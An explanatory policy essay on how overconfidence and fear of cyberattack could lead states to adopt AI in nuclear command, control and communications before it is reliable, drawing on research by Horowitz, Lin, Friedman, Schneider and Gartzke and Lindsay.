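# How overconfidence and cyber vulnerability could lead states to adopt AI in nuclear command too early

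## How nuclear decisions are made and where AI could enter

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces. Nine states have nuclear forces: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Artificial intelligence could do some NC3 tasks, in some cases faster than people can. The danger is that a state hands over a task before the technology is reliable enough for it. As far as outsiders can tell, states still use AI in nuclear command only for support work such as maintenance and monitoring (The News, 2026, citing the latest yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm).

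American officials describe the purpose of their nuclear command system with an "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never work otherwise (Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*). Measures that serve one requirement can undermine the other. A lock that stops an unauthorised launch can also delay an authorised one, and a backup that guarantees retaliation adds another way for retaliation to start by mistake. Much of the argument about AI concerns how much risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch a state should accept to ensure that its weapons work when ordered.

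Most of the detail below is about the United States because it publishes the most. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) found that China and India have released little official information about their command systems. The American system is also very large. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites some estimates that it includes 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems.

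### From sensor to weapon

During the Cold War, American planners had in mind a massive missile attack from Russian territory with little warning. The missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, and ground stations would pass the data to three command centres: the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Warning teams would then judge how confident they were that the attack was real.

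*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how ground radars can detect the missiles in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch. Because the radars work on a different physical principle from the infrared satellites, a fault or trick of the light that misleads one kind of sensor should not mislead the other. Officials call this double check "dual phenomenology". But the president does not have to wait for it. Officers may bring the president into an emergency conference within minutes of launch, and under pressure the president could decide based on the satellite data alone.

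Only the president can order a nuclear strike. Advisers explain the situation over a secure line, and the president can choose from a book of prepared strikes, ask planners for a new one if there is time, or do nothing yet. Knight-Boyle cites expert estimates of less than ten minutes for all of this. To give the order, the president reads out a code that proves his identity. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Land-based missiles can leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the message, submarines need about 15 minutes, and no missile can be called back after launch.

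For land-based missiles, sending and carrying out the order takes about three minutes, and nearly all the remaining time goes to finding out what is happening and deciding what to do. The Congressional Research Service notes that missiles from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the time. That would leave perhaps 12 minutes to detect and assess the attack, confer and decide, so the people running such a system have an understandable reason to want faster software.

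### Why a leader might not be able to wait

A leader has this little time only if they want to launch before the attack lands. This policy, called launch on warning, relies on sensor reports of incoming missiles. A leader could instead launch after the first detonations, which Hays calls launch under attack (other writers use the phrase more loosely), or ride out the whole attack before responding. The United States keeps all three options open and deliberately does not disclose which it would choose.

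Riding out an attack makes sense only for a state with a second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. States usually rely on submarines hidden at sea for this. The enemy knows where missile silos are, so a president who waits may lose the missiles in them. Attacks meant to destroy or disable an opponent's nuclear forces are called counterforce attacks, and they can be conventional or nuclear.

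Strategic stability exists when both sides trust their second-strike capability, so neither gains by using nuclear weapons first, even in a crisis. War is still possible, but according to Horowitz (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, it should happen in a stable situation only if somebody deliberately chooses it, not because one side felt pressed to strike before it was too late.

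Analysts disagree about how much danger the option of a quick launch adds. Critics point to past false alarms and say that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders reply that the president can already choose to delay, and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. That option does exist, but it is of little use to a leader who doubts that orders would still reach the submarines after an attack. The condition of NC3 therefore affects stability.

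One old answer to that doubt is predelegation, in which leaders authorise lower commanders in advance to launch under stated conditions. The Soviet Perimeter system, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if the leadership went silent. In a related practice, British prime ministers write letters telling their submarine captains what to do if all communications are lost. Predelegation protects "always" by weakening "never", since more people can then start a nuclear war with less information. Automated launch, in which a machine's reading of events triggers a launch without a new human decision, makes the same trade and also removes the local commander.

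### Three technologies under one name

Whether nuclear forces already use AI depends on how AI is defined. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Mishra and Reiner write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Part of the difference is that Mishra and Reiner's definition of AI includes software that most people would now call a computer program.

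Fixed-rule automation, the older kind of software, follows instructions that engineers write in advance, such as "if the sensor reading has these features, report a launch." The same input always produces the same output, so engineers who find an error can trace it to a rule and change that rule. Missile-warning systems rely on this kind of software and pass the results to human operators to check. The software fails when something happens that the engineers did not think of.

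In machine learning for a single task, engineers give a program many examples, and it adjusts its internal settings until it can sort new cases, such as telling a missile plume from sunlight on a cloud. It can handle clutter that nobody could write rules for. Data fusion is a natural use. The US-Canadian warning command has a tool called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. But no large record of nuclear attacks exists, so developers of a warning algorithm would have to train it on simulated ones, as Horowitz points out. Such programs often output a confidence figure, but if they were trained on simulated attacks, that figure is only as reliable as the simulation.

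Language models are AI systems that are trained on text and use language to answer questions, plan and act. The same model can summarise an intelligence report, draft a list of military options and operate other software. This breadth makes them attractive to busy staff but hard to test, because nobody can list everything users will ask. Shanahan considered the models of September 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. He also thought they posed a more immediate risk than their distance from the weapons suggests, because officials may use them for ordinary analysis that is later used in a nuclear assessment.

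A good safety record for fixed-rule automation is therefore weak evidence about the safety of the other two technologies. If a state has run automated radars for decades without disaster, that experience is with systems whose rules engineers can read.

### The tasks, and what an error would do

Early warning can fail in two ways. A false positive reports an attack that is not happening and needlessly starts the president's ten minutes to decide. A false negative misses a real attack, or recognises it late, and leaves the leader less time to respond. Good software might reduce both, and Hays thinks that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so give leaders more time to confer. But Horowitz warns that a state that trusts the software completely might cut the number of watch officers, leaving fewer people to question its output. And if one model merges the satellite and radar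 data, the two sources become a weaker check on each other, because a single flaw or act of tampering can affect both.

Tracking enemy forces means searching satellite images and other data for mobile launchers and submarines. A false report that a hidden submarine has been found could persuade a leader that a disarming first strike would work. This task is unusual in that success is dangerous too. Shanahan argues that if AI could reliably locate mobile launchers or submerged submarines, the state that owns them would lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and the incentive to strike first would grow. The same might happen if that state only believed the tracking worked.

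Most nuclear planning happens in peacetime. Staff at Strategic Command match weapons to targets and keep the president's book of options current, for instance by removing Russian silos that no longer exist. If an AI model misidentified a target or underestimated the deaths around it, the error would go into the book and could remain there until a president, with only a few minutes to choose, picked that option. Lawyers and officers review the plans and might catch the error. They review options devised during a crisis more quickly, so they are presumably less likely to catch errors in them.

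A decision-support system gathers information, assesses it or proposes options while a person decides. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that an algorithm could give commanders a menu of responses that leaves out more creative human solutions. Commanders would find it hard to notice if the menu lacked an option that would have ended the crisis, because everything on the screen might be true. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* adds that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

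AI could reroute messages around jammed or damaged communications links faster than any operator. If it makes a mistake, an order may not arrive. It could also accidentally leave an important decision-maker out of the new route, which Hays describes as a partial "de-facto devolution" of authority to whoever is still connected.

Network defence can similarly fail in two ways. Intrusion-detection software may miss an intruder who is altering the warning data. It may also falsely detect an intruder and cut off a healthy command post during a crisis, which the people inside could easily mistake for the start of an attack. One of the gravest risks, according to Hays, is a design in which software that detects deception also triggers retaliation.

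An error in automated launch can lead directly to the worst outcome. If the system acts on a false warning, the result is accidental use, meaning nuclear use that nobody chose. The system could also fail to respond to a real attack, a fault that would become apparent only after deterrence had failed. Errors in tracking and decision support more often lead to inadvertent escalation, in which conventional fighting unintentionally results in nuclear use. In that case, a leader still chooses to fire, but does so based on false information.

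### What "a human decides" leaves open

Several governments have said that humans will keep control of nuclear use. Read narrowly, that promise covers only the last of these seven tasks. Suppose a president orders a strike 12 minutes after the first alarm. By then, one model has classified the heat plumes as missiles, another has estimated where they will land, and a third has ranked the possible responses. The president legally made the decision, but machines selected almost everything he saw.

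American policy keeps a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision, according to the Congressional Research Service, and "informing" should include early warning. But "in the loop" could describe an officer who compares the raw radar returns with the satellite data, or one who only presses "accept" on a screen that shows one answer. SIPRI finds that states have no shared understanding of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "human control".

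AI could also enter through intelligence tools and conventional sensors, which feed nuclear assessments but are not part of NC3. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know AI has shaped the information they see. He wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI (which includes language models) in assessments that support nuclear options. That seems a modest request, and it would at least let a president ask about AI's role in an assessment.

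### Premature adoption

Using AI in nuclear command can be worthwhile, because people make errors too and a warning system with fewer false alarms would be a real gain. But users' trust in the system should match its actual reliability, which is called calibration. Horowitz describes a common life cycle for new technologies. During an early period of hype, people think a technology works better than it does. Later, they may distrust it even though it has become good.

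Premature adoption is a failure on the hype side of that cycle. It happens when a state gives AI a nuclear task before the system's real error rate, including its error rate under attack, is low enough to justify the change. This could result from overconfidence, the belief that a capability works better, or is more certain to work, than the evidence warrants. It could also result from fear that an opponent's cyberattack could cut leaders off from their weapons, which makes an AI system of doubtful reliability look better than having no way to retaliate.

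Overconfidence lowers the error rate leaders perceive, and fear raises the rate they will tolerate, so the two pressures can add up. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a warning system errs in 4 of every 1,000 ambiguous events, and leaders judging soberly would accept no more than 1. Overconfident leaders who think the rate is 2 will still refuse the system. Frightened leaders who know the rate is 4 but would now tolerate 3 will also refuse it. Leaders who are both overconfident and frightened will believe the rate is 2, tolerate 3, and adopt a system that errs four times as often as they should accept.

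## Why overconfidence could bring AI in too early

How badly leaders misjudge a system's error rate depends partly on how long that kind of system has been in use. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, based his 2026 account of AI and nuclear risk on this idea. He expects trust in each use of AI to pass through three periods, and he thinks states are most likely to make a dangerous mistake in the first.

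### Three periods of trust

At first, people think a technology works better than it does. Horowitz calls this the automation bias period, after people's tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. In the next period, the trust gap, the technology has kept improving, but early accidents and disappointments have led people to trust it less than it deserves. In the calibrated period, experience brings people's trust in line with how well the technology works.

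In the automation bias period, people adopt systems too soon and check them too little. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz gave the example of an algorithm that is right 80% of the time but that its users treat as 95% accurate. Over 100 judgements, those users would get 20 errors when they expected 5, and they would probably have planned their staffing and double checks for 5.

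In the trust gap, people make the opposite mistake and reject technology that is ready to use. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, and their army probably fought worse as a result. In a nuclear setting, officers might ignore software that correctly identifies a false alarm. Systems still make errors in the calibrated period, but people know roughly how many to expect.

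Horowitz thinks the automation bias period is the most dangerous for strategic stability. A state that wrongly refuses a warning algorithm keeps procedures whose faults it knows, while wrongly adopting one may also remove the watch officers who would have caught the algorithm's errors. One such officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged a Soviet satellite warning to be false in 1983. Overconfidence can also embolden leaders who believe AI has found the enemy's missiles.

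Hype does little harm unless militaries field the technology, so Horowitz sees the greatest danger in algorithms that are good enough to win supporters but still have serious safety problems. Very fast progress might fix those problems before they mattered, and very slow progress would keep militaries from buying the system. A tool can therefore become more dangerous for a while as it improves. An officer won't rely on an algorithm that does no better than a coin toss, but will find it hard to overrule one that has been right nine times out of ten.

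Horowitz describes the graph as notional and lists several exceptions. DVD players never went through a hype period, and a bad accident can return a technology to an earlier stage. Different uses of a technology can also be at different stages, so an air force might be well calibrated about software that predicts engine failures but badly overconfident about software that detects launches. He also suggests that a small trust gap could be healthy in missile warning, because operators with some doubts about a good algorithm are more likely to catch its rare mistakes.

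The model is also hard to apply to nuclear warning because people become calibrated through experience, and nobody has experience of a large nuclear attack. Operators can learn over the years how often a system raises false alarms, but not how it would perform in a real attack, especially if the enemy was trying to deceive it. They may therefore never reach the calibrated period for that part of the job.

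### Evidence that officials are too sure of themselves

The best measurement of overconfidence among national security officials comes from a survey that was not about AI. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. He asked them to estimate the chances that various statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and they were wrong more than a quarter of the time when they were completely certain.

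The officials also tended to believe the claims they were shown. Friedman gave some of them a statement, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and gave others the reverse. The average probabilities they assigned to the two versions should have added up to 100%, but came to 110%. If the same habit carries over to a warning centre, an officer who sees "missile launch detected" on a screen will start out slightly too ready to believe it.

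Some of this overconfidence can be corrected. Friedman had a random group of officials read about how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took about two minutes, and their answers improved. He measured accuracy by average squared error, where lower is better, and the score fell from 0.291 to 0.274. But even the warned group did worse on average than an official who answered "50%" to every question, who would have scored 0.250.

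These were quick answers to a survey, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found them underconfident. So the survey is good evidence about intuition under time pressure, which matters for a president with ten minutes to decide, but weaker evidence about procurement, where officials have years to think and other people check their work. Friedman's sample also leaves out countries, such as China, that do not send officials to NATO-linked colleges.

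For procurement, the evidence comes from past weapons programmes, and *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) collects American examples. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of the Nike-X missile defence system. The successor programme opened only one site, in 1975, and it closed within months because of its cost and doubts about whether it would work against a large attack. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun before cancelling it in 2021.

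Lin attributes overconfidence to psychology, a military culture that prizes a "can-do" attitude, and the incentives of programme managers, who need to sound optimistic to keep their funding. New technology also has no record of failure to set against the promises made for it. Lin said in *New Tech, Old Traps* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast, that supporters can therefore describe it in a way that "glosses over difficulties".

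Lin chose these cases to illustrate optimism, so they do not show how common it is. Most of them also ended in cancellation or closure, which fits poorly with a theory of premature adoption. The overconfidence wasted a great deal of money but seldom put a dangerous system into service. For AI to enter nuclear command too early, overconfidence in it has to persist through testing.

The political scientist Dominic Johnson argues, in Lin's summary, that overconfidence persists because in moderation it helps leaders seize opportunities and keep going after setbacks, and that it becomes destructive only in excess. Moderate overconfidence may help a general on campaign or an engineer with a difficult prototype, but it is hard to see how it would help a missile-warning officer.

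Jennifer Mitzen and Randall Schweller, also political scientists, describe a related danger they call misplaced certainty. Leaders feel sure they know an opponent's capabilities or intentions, are wrong, and stay sure despite evidence to the contrary. Many theories of war instead begin with leaders who are unsure of each other's intentions and fear the worst. Mitzen, Schweller, and Johnson did not develop these ideas for AI, but a screen that shows a confidence figure could easily turn a leader's reasonable doubt into misplaced certainty.

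### Three things to be overconfident about

The most obvious form of overconfidence is trusting the AI tool itself too much. Lin describes a Pentagon test of an experimental algorithm for detecting surface-to-surface missiles. The developers had trained it on images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, yet it reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. A commander who trusted that 90% figure would have been more misled than one without the algorithm.

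Leaders can also be overconfident about their own cyber weapons. A state that thinks it can disable an enemy's nuclear command may expect to win a crisis by striking first. Lin cites research by Heidi Demarest, Tyler Jost and Robert Schub that traces officials' optimism about cyber coercion to military culture more than to expertise. The opponent has to consider what such a confident rival might do, and may automate its own nuclear command too early in response.

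The third possible mistake is to overrate automation as a cure for vulnerability. A state that fears an attack would cut its leaders off from their missiles might build software that can assess an attack and pass on orders without them. The software could work as intended and still leave the state no safer, because it would give opponents something else to attack. Horowitz notes that they could hack a warning algorithm, feed it false signals or corrupt its training data.

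Lin calls the underlying error the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will settle a competition for good. In the early 1970s the United States put several warheads on each missile, expecting to keep that advantage for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did the same with larger missiles that could carry more warheads, and each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own. The American warheads worked, but officials had misjudged what they would achieve, and no technical test would have revealed that mistake.

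Horowitz's three periods describe trust in the AI itself, which is only part of the problem. A military could know its algorithm's exact error rate and still be wrong about its cyber weapons or how automation would affect its security.

Peter Rautenbach, who began researching the subject on a Cambridge fellowship in 2022, had earlier linked overconfidence more directly to premature predelegation. He used "predelegation" more broadly than most nuclear strategists do. In his view, a state effectively delegates authority to a machine whenever its people stop questioning the machine's output, even if the law still reserves the decision for the president. He argued that human doubt has helped prevent nuclear war, and that a fast system that presents its output as certain but cannot explain it would erode that doubt.

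This kind of delegation can happen without anyone formally approving it, which makes it much more plausible than a president handing launch codes to a computer. It is also much harder to detect or prove. An officer who agrees with a machine 200 times in a row may have stopped thinking, but the record would look the same if the machine had been right every time.

### Which states would take the risk

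Overconfidence affects every government to some degree, so Horowitz looks for conditions that would make some of them act on it. The most important is doubt about their second-strike capability. A faster but less reliable system offers little to a state that is sure it can retaliate, however quickly an opponent attacks, but much more to one that fears losing its leaders or missiles in the first hour. Even if AI were kept out of nuclear systems, it could increase that fear by speeding up conventional war.

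Fear can lead to overconfidence. Lin describes how people who want to believe a claim ask "Can I believe this?", while people who dislike it ask "Must I believe this?" Leaders who badly need a warning system to work will tend to ask only whether they can believe it works, and so underestimate its error rate.

Insecure states have remedies other than AI, though. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which introduces the collection containing Horowitz's article, suggests that they might launch on warning, lower the threshold for nuclear use or predelegate authority to commanders. They could also build more missiles, and Horowitz thinks China is expanding its nuclear arsenal partly because it wants a more reliable deterrent. The second-strike hypothesis explains why a state would want to act, but not why it would choose AI over these other remedies.

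Conventional inferiority adds to the pressure, since a state that expects to lose a conventional war may rely on its nuclear weapons earlier. Distrust of a state's own officers might add to it too. Autocrats worry about coups and about soldiers who might refuse an order, and Horowitz argues that AI would let them put fewer people between themselves and the weapons. But autocrats also dislike giving up power, even to machines, so they would most likely automate their subordinates' jobs and not their own. This would make their orders more likely to be obeyed, but it would also remove officers who might notice that a warning was false.

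A race with rivals could leave states less time to test AI. Peter W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, argues in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that governments see AI as a contest in which falling behind means losing everything. He thinks arms races are most dangerous at the start, when leaders do not yet understand the new weapons. Before 1914, many leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. They went to war quickly and ended up in four years of trench warfare.

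By these standards, the United States is among the lower-risk states. It has the most secure second strike and the strongest conventional forces, and it chose to keep crews in its new B-21 bomber. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on using AI to protect nuclear command networks. Horowitz advises worrying about North Korea instead.

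That is a little too comforting, since most of Lin's examples of misplaced optimism are American. He also reports that a system called FORGE now uses machine learning to help process data from American infrared warning satellites, which goes beyond maintenance and monitoring. Lin counts this as a success because the satellites can detect fainter launches earlier and track them for longer. The greater sensitivity is valuable as long as false alarms do not also increase.

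Russia is the hardest case to classify. Its very large arsenal should make it confident, but Horowitz notes that it has worried for decades about an American strike on its leadership. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, and Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. But the little known about Russian thinking suggests scepticism about letting machines decide on a launch.

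Horowitz attributes the Russian projects to conventional weakness and fear of a decapitation strike, and he may be right. But this reasoning becomes circular if analysts infer Russia's insecurity partly from its interest in automation and then use that interest as evidence that insecurity causes automation.

North Korea meets every condition. Its arsenal is small, its conventional forces are much weaker than those of its opponents, and its ruler has good reason to distrust his generals. It is also the state outsiders know least about, and Horowitz admits that he has no idea what its leaders think about AI. Pakistan fits the conditions less well. It is conventionally weaker than India, and Horowitz suggests that it might be tempted by automation if it sees its forces as highly vulnerable. But Pakistan's army largely controls the nuclear arsenal, so it has less reason to remove its own officers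 from the process than a dictator who fears his generals.

Horowitz also raises the possibility that only the United States has a truly secure second strike, or will have one once AI improves conventional weapons. Russia, China and most other nuclear states would then face some pressure to adopt riskier launch policies, and the dangerous cases would no longer be limited to a few small states.

### The case that states will hold back

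Singer mainly objects that leaders will never give up the most important decision of their lives. Politicians are confident in their own judgement, and an elected leader who proposed trusting a machine with nuclear war would face a public outcry. In China, one man holds the authority to launch and is unlikely to share it. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

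Horowitz accepts much of this. He draws on the political scientist Dan Reiter, who argues that leaders work hard to keep the final say over escalation so that they always have a way out. Horowitz thinks this wish for control has so far outweighed the temptation to automate. The Chinese procurement record fits that view, although a secret nuclear project would probably not appear in published requests.

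The objection is convincing for automated launch in peacetime, but less so for a leader who expects to be killed before he can give an order, because an automatic backup might then look like the only way to keep control. Like any promise of human control over launch, it hardly applies to warning, tracking or decision support. Singer also worries about overconfident leaders who misread what AI can do, so he and Horowitz disagree less than his title suggests.

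Militaries also test their equipment. Horowitz points out that they badly want their systems to work, and that the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American military. The Pentagon found the flaw in the missile-recognition algorithm during a test, which supports his point. But the testers found it by changing the viewing angle, which they knew might matter. Nobody can be sure which changes matter for nuclear warning until an attack comes.

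Rejecting good tools is also risky. Tired and badly trained people make mistakes too, so Horowitz asks what any new system would replace and how well that worked. Human operators learn to recognise an attack from the same kind of simulated data as an algorithm would. If software could spot a false alarm two minutes sooner, a state that rejected it out of caution would be choosing a higher risk of accidental war. Horowitz thinks the Pentagon adopts proven AI too slowly far more often than too quickly.

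This is a strong argument against a blanket ban, but premature adoption is still a concern. A state can keep its watch officers and run new software alongside its existing procedures for years to compare the results. The danger comes from replacing those procedures before anyone knows how well the software works. Overconfident officials are likely to do that because keeping the old procedures will look like a waste of money.

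Horowitz also told the Texas National Security Review how he might be wrong in the other direction. Militaries might add many small AI tools, each good but imperfect, that together might create a risk nobody could trace to any one of them. He finds this risk hard to state precisely, let alone measure. It is still worrying, because the testing he relies on usually examines one system at a time.

Some parts of the theory have more evidence behind them than others. Friedman's survey solidly supports the claim that officials are too sure of their judgements, and experimental work by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn suggests that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to overtrust it. The three periods are an extrapolation from rifles, drones and business products, and the arguments about second strikes and autocracies are conjectures with a few suggestive Russian examples. Horowitz acknowledges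 that AI in nuclear systems is too new to judge empirically.

Even with more data, the second-strike hypothesis would be hard to test, because rich and secure states tend to get new technology first. The United States already uses machine learning in its warning satellites, and North Korea may have nothing comparable. Horowitz's prediction is about dangerous uses of AI, so researchers would have to agree on which uses are dangerous before checking which states had adopted them.

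## How fear of cyberattack pushes states towards automation

A leader who doubts that orders would reach the submarines cannot count on a second strike. The threat of cyberattack adds to that doubt, so an automated system that could fire without an order looks like a solution.

In this debate, a vulnerability is a weakness in a state's own NC3 that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a cyber capability that uses a weakness in an opponent's NC3. A government knows which exploits it has but can only guess at its remaining vulnerabilities, because it tries to fix the ones it finds.

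### Attacks on control and attacks on data

Nuclear command once ran on telephone lines, analogue processors and floppy disks. Lindsay (2019) explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that digital systems brought improvements. More sensors help staff tell true warnings from false ones, and better encryption helps crews check that an order is genuine. But more software and connections also give intruders more places to get in.

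American officials have worried about cyberattacks on nuclear command since at least 1983, when President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who hacks into the US-Canadian warning command. Reagan reportedly asked his staff whether this could happen, and the country's top general replied that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) reports that a 2015 audit of American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) still found "known capability gaps or deficiencies". It also notes that faulty computer parts have produced false launch warnings, and that an attacker could in principle cause such warnings deliberately.

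An attack on control stops orders from getting through, while an attack on data leaves the system running but falsifies its information or makes staff distrust it. The United States apparently planned both against the Soviet Union. According to documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, a programme called Canopy Wing would have blocked Soviet communications just before an attack and used computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

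A leader who fears losing control in a cyberattack may want a machine that can act without him, but one who fears false data should want more people and slower procedures, because a machine would act on the false data. A government that automates in response to cyber threats in general could therefore reduce one danger while making the other worse.

Neither sort of attack is easy. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws within weeks of its discovery. Lindsay expects a working nuclear command system to be an even harder target. The attacker would need detailed intelligence, rehearsals, and some idea of how the enemy's staff would cope when equipment failed. It would also want its own nuclear weapons in case the operation went wrong. The most likely attackers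 are therefore other nuclear states rather than terrorists or teenage hackers.

### What a frightened state might do

Scholars make three predictions about a government that thinks an enemy could break into its nuclear command. The most alarming is that it would strike first, while it still could. This seems most plausible for a state with few weapons and weak conventional forces. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) notes that North Korea's 2022 nuclear law threatens pre-emptive nuclear war if its leaders judge that a "fatal military attack" on important strategic targets is coming.

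Other scholars predict that states will respond to cyberattacks with restraint. Schneider reviews studies of past cyber incidents, conventional wars, wargames and surveys, most of which find that cyber operations do not make crises more violent. Their effects are usually limited and temporary, and people seem to react less emotionally to a hacked network than to a bombed building. Gartzke and Lindsay add that a state that discovers a breach learns it is weaker than it thought, which could make it more willing to compromise. But almost none of this evidence comes from attacks on nuclear command, so it is only a rough guide to how a leader would react to one.

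The remaining prediction is that a frightened state would change its own procedures. Schneider argues that a state without a secure second strike may put its forces on higher alert and predelegate launch authority, and that both make accidental use more likely. The same reasoning supports automated launch, which also keeps retaliation possible after leaders lose contact with their forces.

This prediction is compatible with the evidence for restraint, which mostly comes from studies of what people do after a cyberattack. A government can automate years before an attack, in peacetime, without feeling that it has escalated anything. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) found some support for both the prediction and restraint in a wargame with 580 players. Vulnerability did not push players into an immediate nuclear strike, but it did encourage predelegation and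 automation.

### An advantage that nobody can reveal

A nuclear missile is nearly as effective after an enemy has seen it. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases, because an enemy who knew all about the missiles still could not reliably stop them. This openness helped keep the peace, as each side could see that a war would be a disaster.

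An enemy who learns about a cyber weapon can usually repair the weakness it exploits. A state that has secretly disabled an opponent's nuclear command therefore has a huge advantage that it cannot use as a threat, which Gartzke and Lindsay call the cyber commitment problem. The opponent will dismiss a vague threat as a bluff, but will know what to fix if the threat is detailed enough to be believable.

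As an example with invented numbers, suppose two nuclear states quarrel over something worth 10 units to one of them, and that state would lose 100 units if its opponent retaliated with nuclear weapons. If that state were sure of retaliation, it would back down. But if it has secretly disabled most of its opponent's command system, it might put the chance of retaliation at 5%. Its expected loss is then 5 units, less than the 10 at stake, so it stands firm. The opponent still thinks its deterrent works, expects the other side to give way, and stands firm too.

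Lindsay considers this the most dangerous of the 21 routes from cyber operations to nuclear escalation that he lists, because both states have reasoned correctly from what they know. Most of the other routes require somebody to panic, misread a signal or make a mistake. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, models the idea more formally. It starts from the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to swerve first, and adds a cyber capability that one or both players may secretly hold.

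The attacker may also wrongly believe that its exploit has disabled the opponent's command. It will then refuse to back down, just as it would if the exploit had worked, and will face the retaliation it had discounted. Lindsay calls this "counterforce overconfidence", and it can start a war even if the exploit does nothing.

Detecting the intrusion does not necessarily make a crisis safer. If the target finds a breach that it cannot repair in time, it may seek a compromise, but it may also fire before it loses more. If it repairs the breach, both sides can again agree on the balance of power, but the target now has good reason to think its opponent is planning an attack. A state that wrongly believes an enemy is inside its network feels the same pressure as one that has been penetrated. Even harmless spying can create this pressure, because a program that only collects information may look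 just like one used to prepare an attack.

Secrecy also makes the fear of attack hard to remove in peacetime, though Gartzke and Lindsay wrote about crises and not about automation. A rival cannot prove that it has no exploit. Lindsay thinks that cyber arms control would not be believable either, because states that depend on deception would have to promise not to deceive. An automated backup is attractive because it does not depend on a rival's honesty. The best argument for automated launch is probably that it might deter an attack on the leadership if the rival knows about it, because silencing the leaders would no longer prevent retaliation.

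However, Gartzke and Lindsay expect states to underestimate their vulnerability and keep relying on a deterrent that may no longer work. If they are right, few governments will automate out of fear of cyberattack. The exceptions would probably be weak states that face a much stronger cyber power. Gartzke and Lindsay consider the United States and North Korea one of the most dangerous pairs, and North Korea is also the state that best fits Horowitz's conditions for risky automation.

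### Why the shape of the network matters

Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks scholars have reached contradictory conclusions partly because they ignore how nuclear networks are built. She calls sensors, command posts and weapons "nodes", and the communications links between them "pathways". A node with many links is a "hub". The internet has so many small nodes and alternative routes that it keeps working after losing many of them, but a network with a few big hubs can collapse after losing one or two.

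Nuclear states have good reasons to use hubs anyway. Fewer command posts mean fewer people who could issue a false or unauthorised order, and a centralised network is also faster and cheaper.

The other important feature is entanglement, meaning that the same equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Schneider uses entanglement and the shape of the network together to predict which danger is greatest.

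| | Few large hubs, few pathways | Many small nodes, many pathways |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear and conventional systems entangled** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Nuclear and conventional systems separate** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

If a network has a few hubs that serve only nuclear forces, an attacker knows what to hit and can be fairly confident about the effect, so a deliberate first strike becomes more tempting. If the same hubs also run a conventional war, an enemy may attack them for ordinary military reasons and unintentionally blind the other side's nuclear forces. A large, entangled network has no single obvious target, but it can be too complicated for even its operators to predict what a failure will do.

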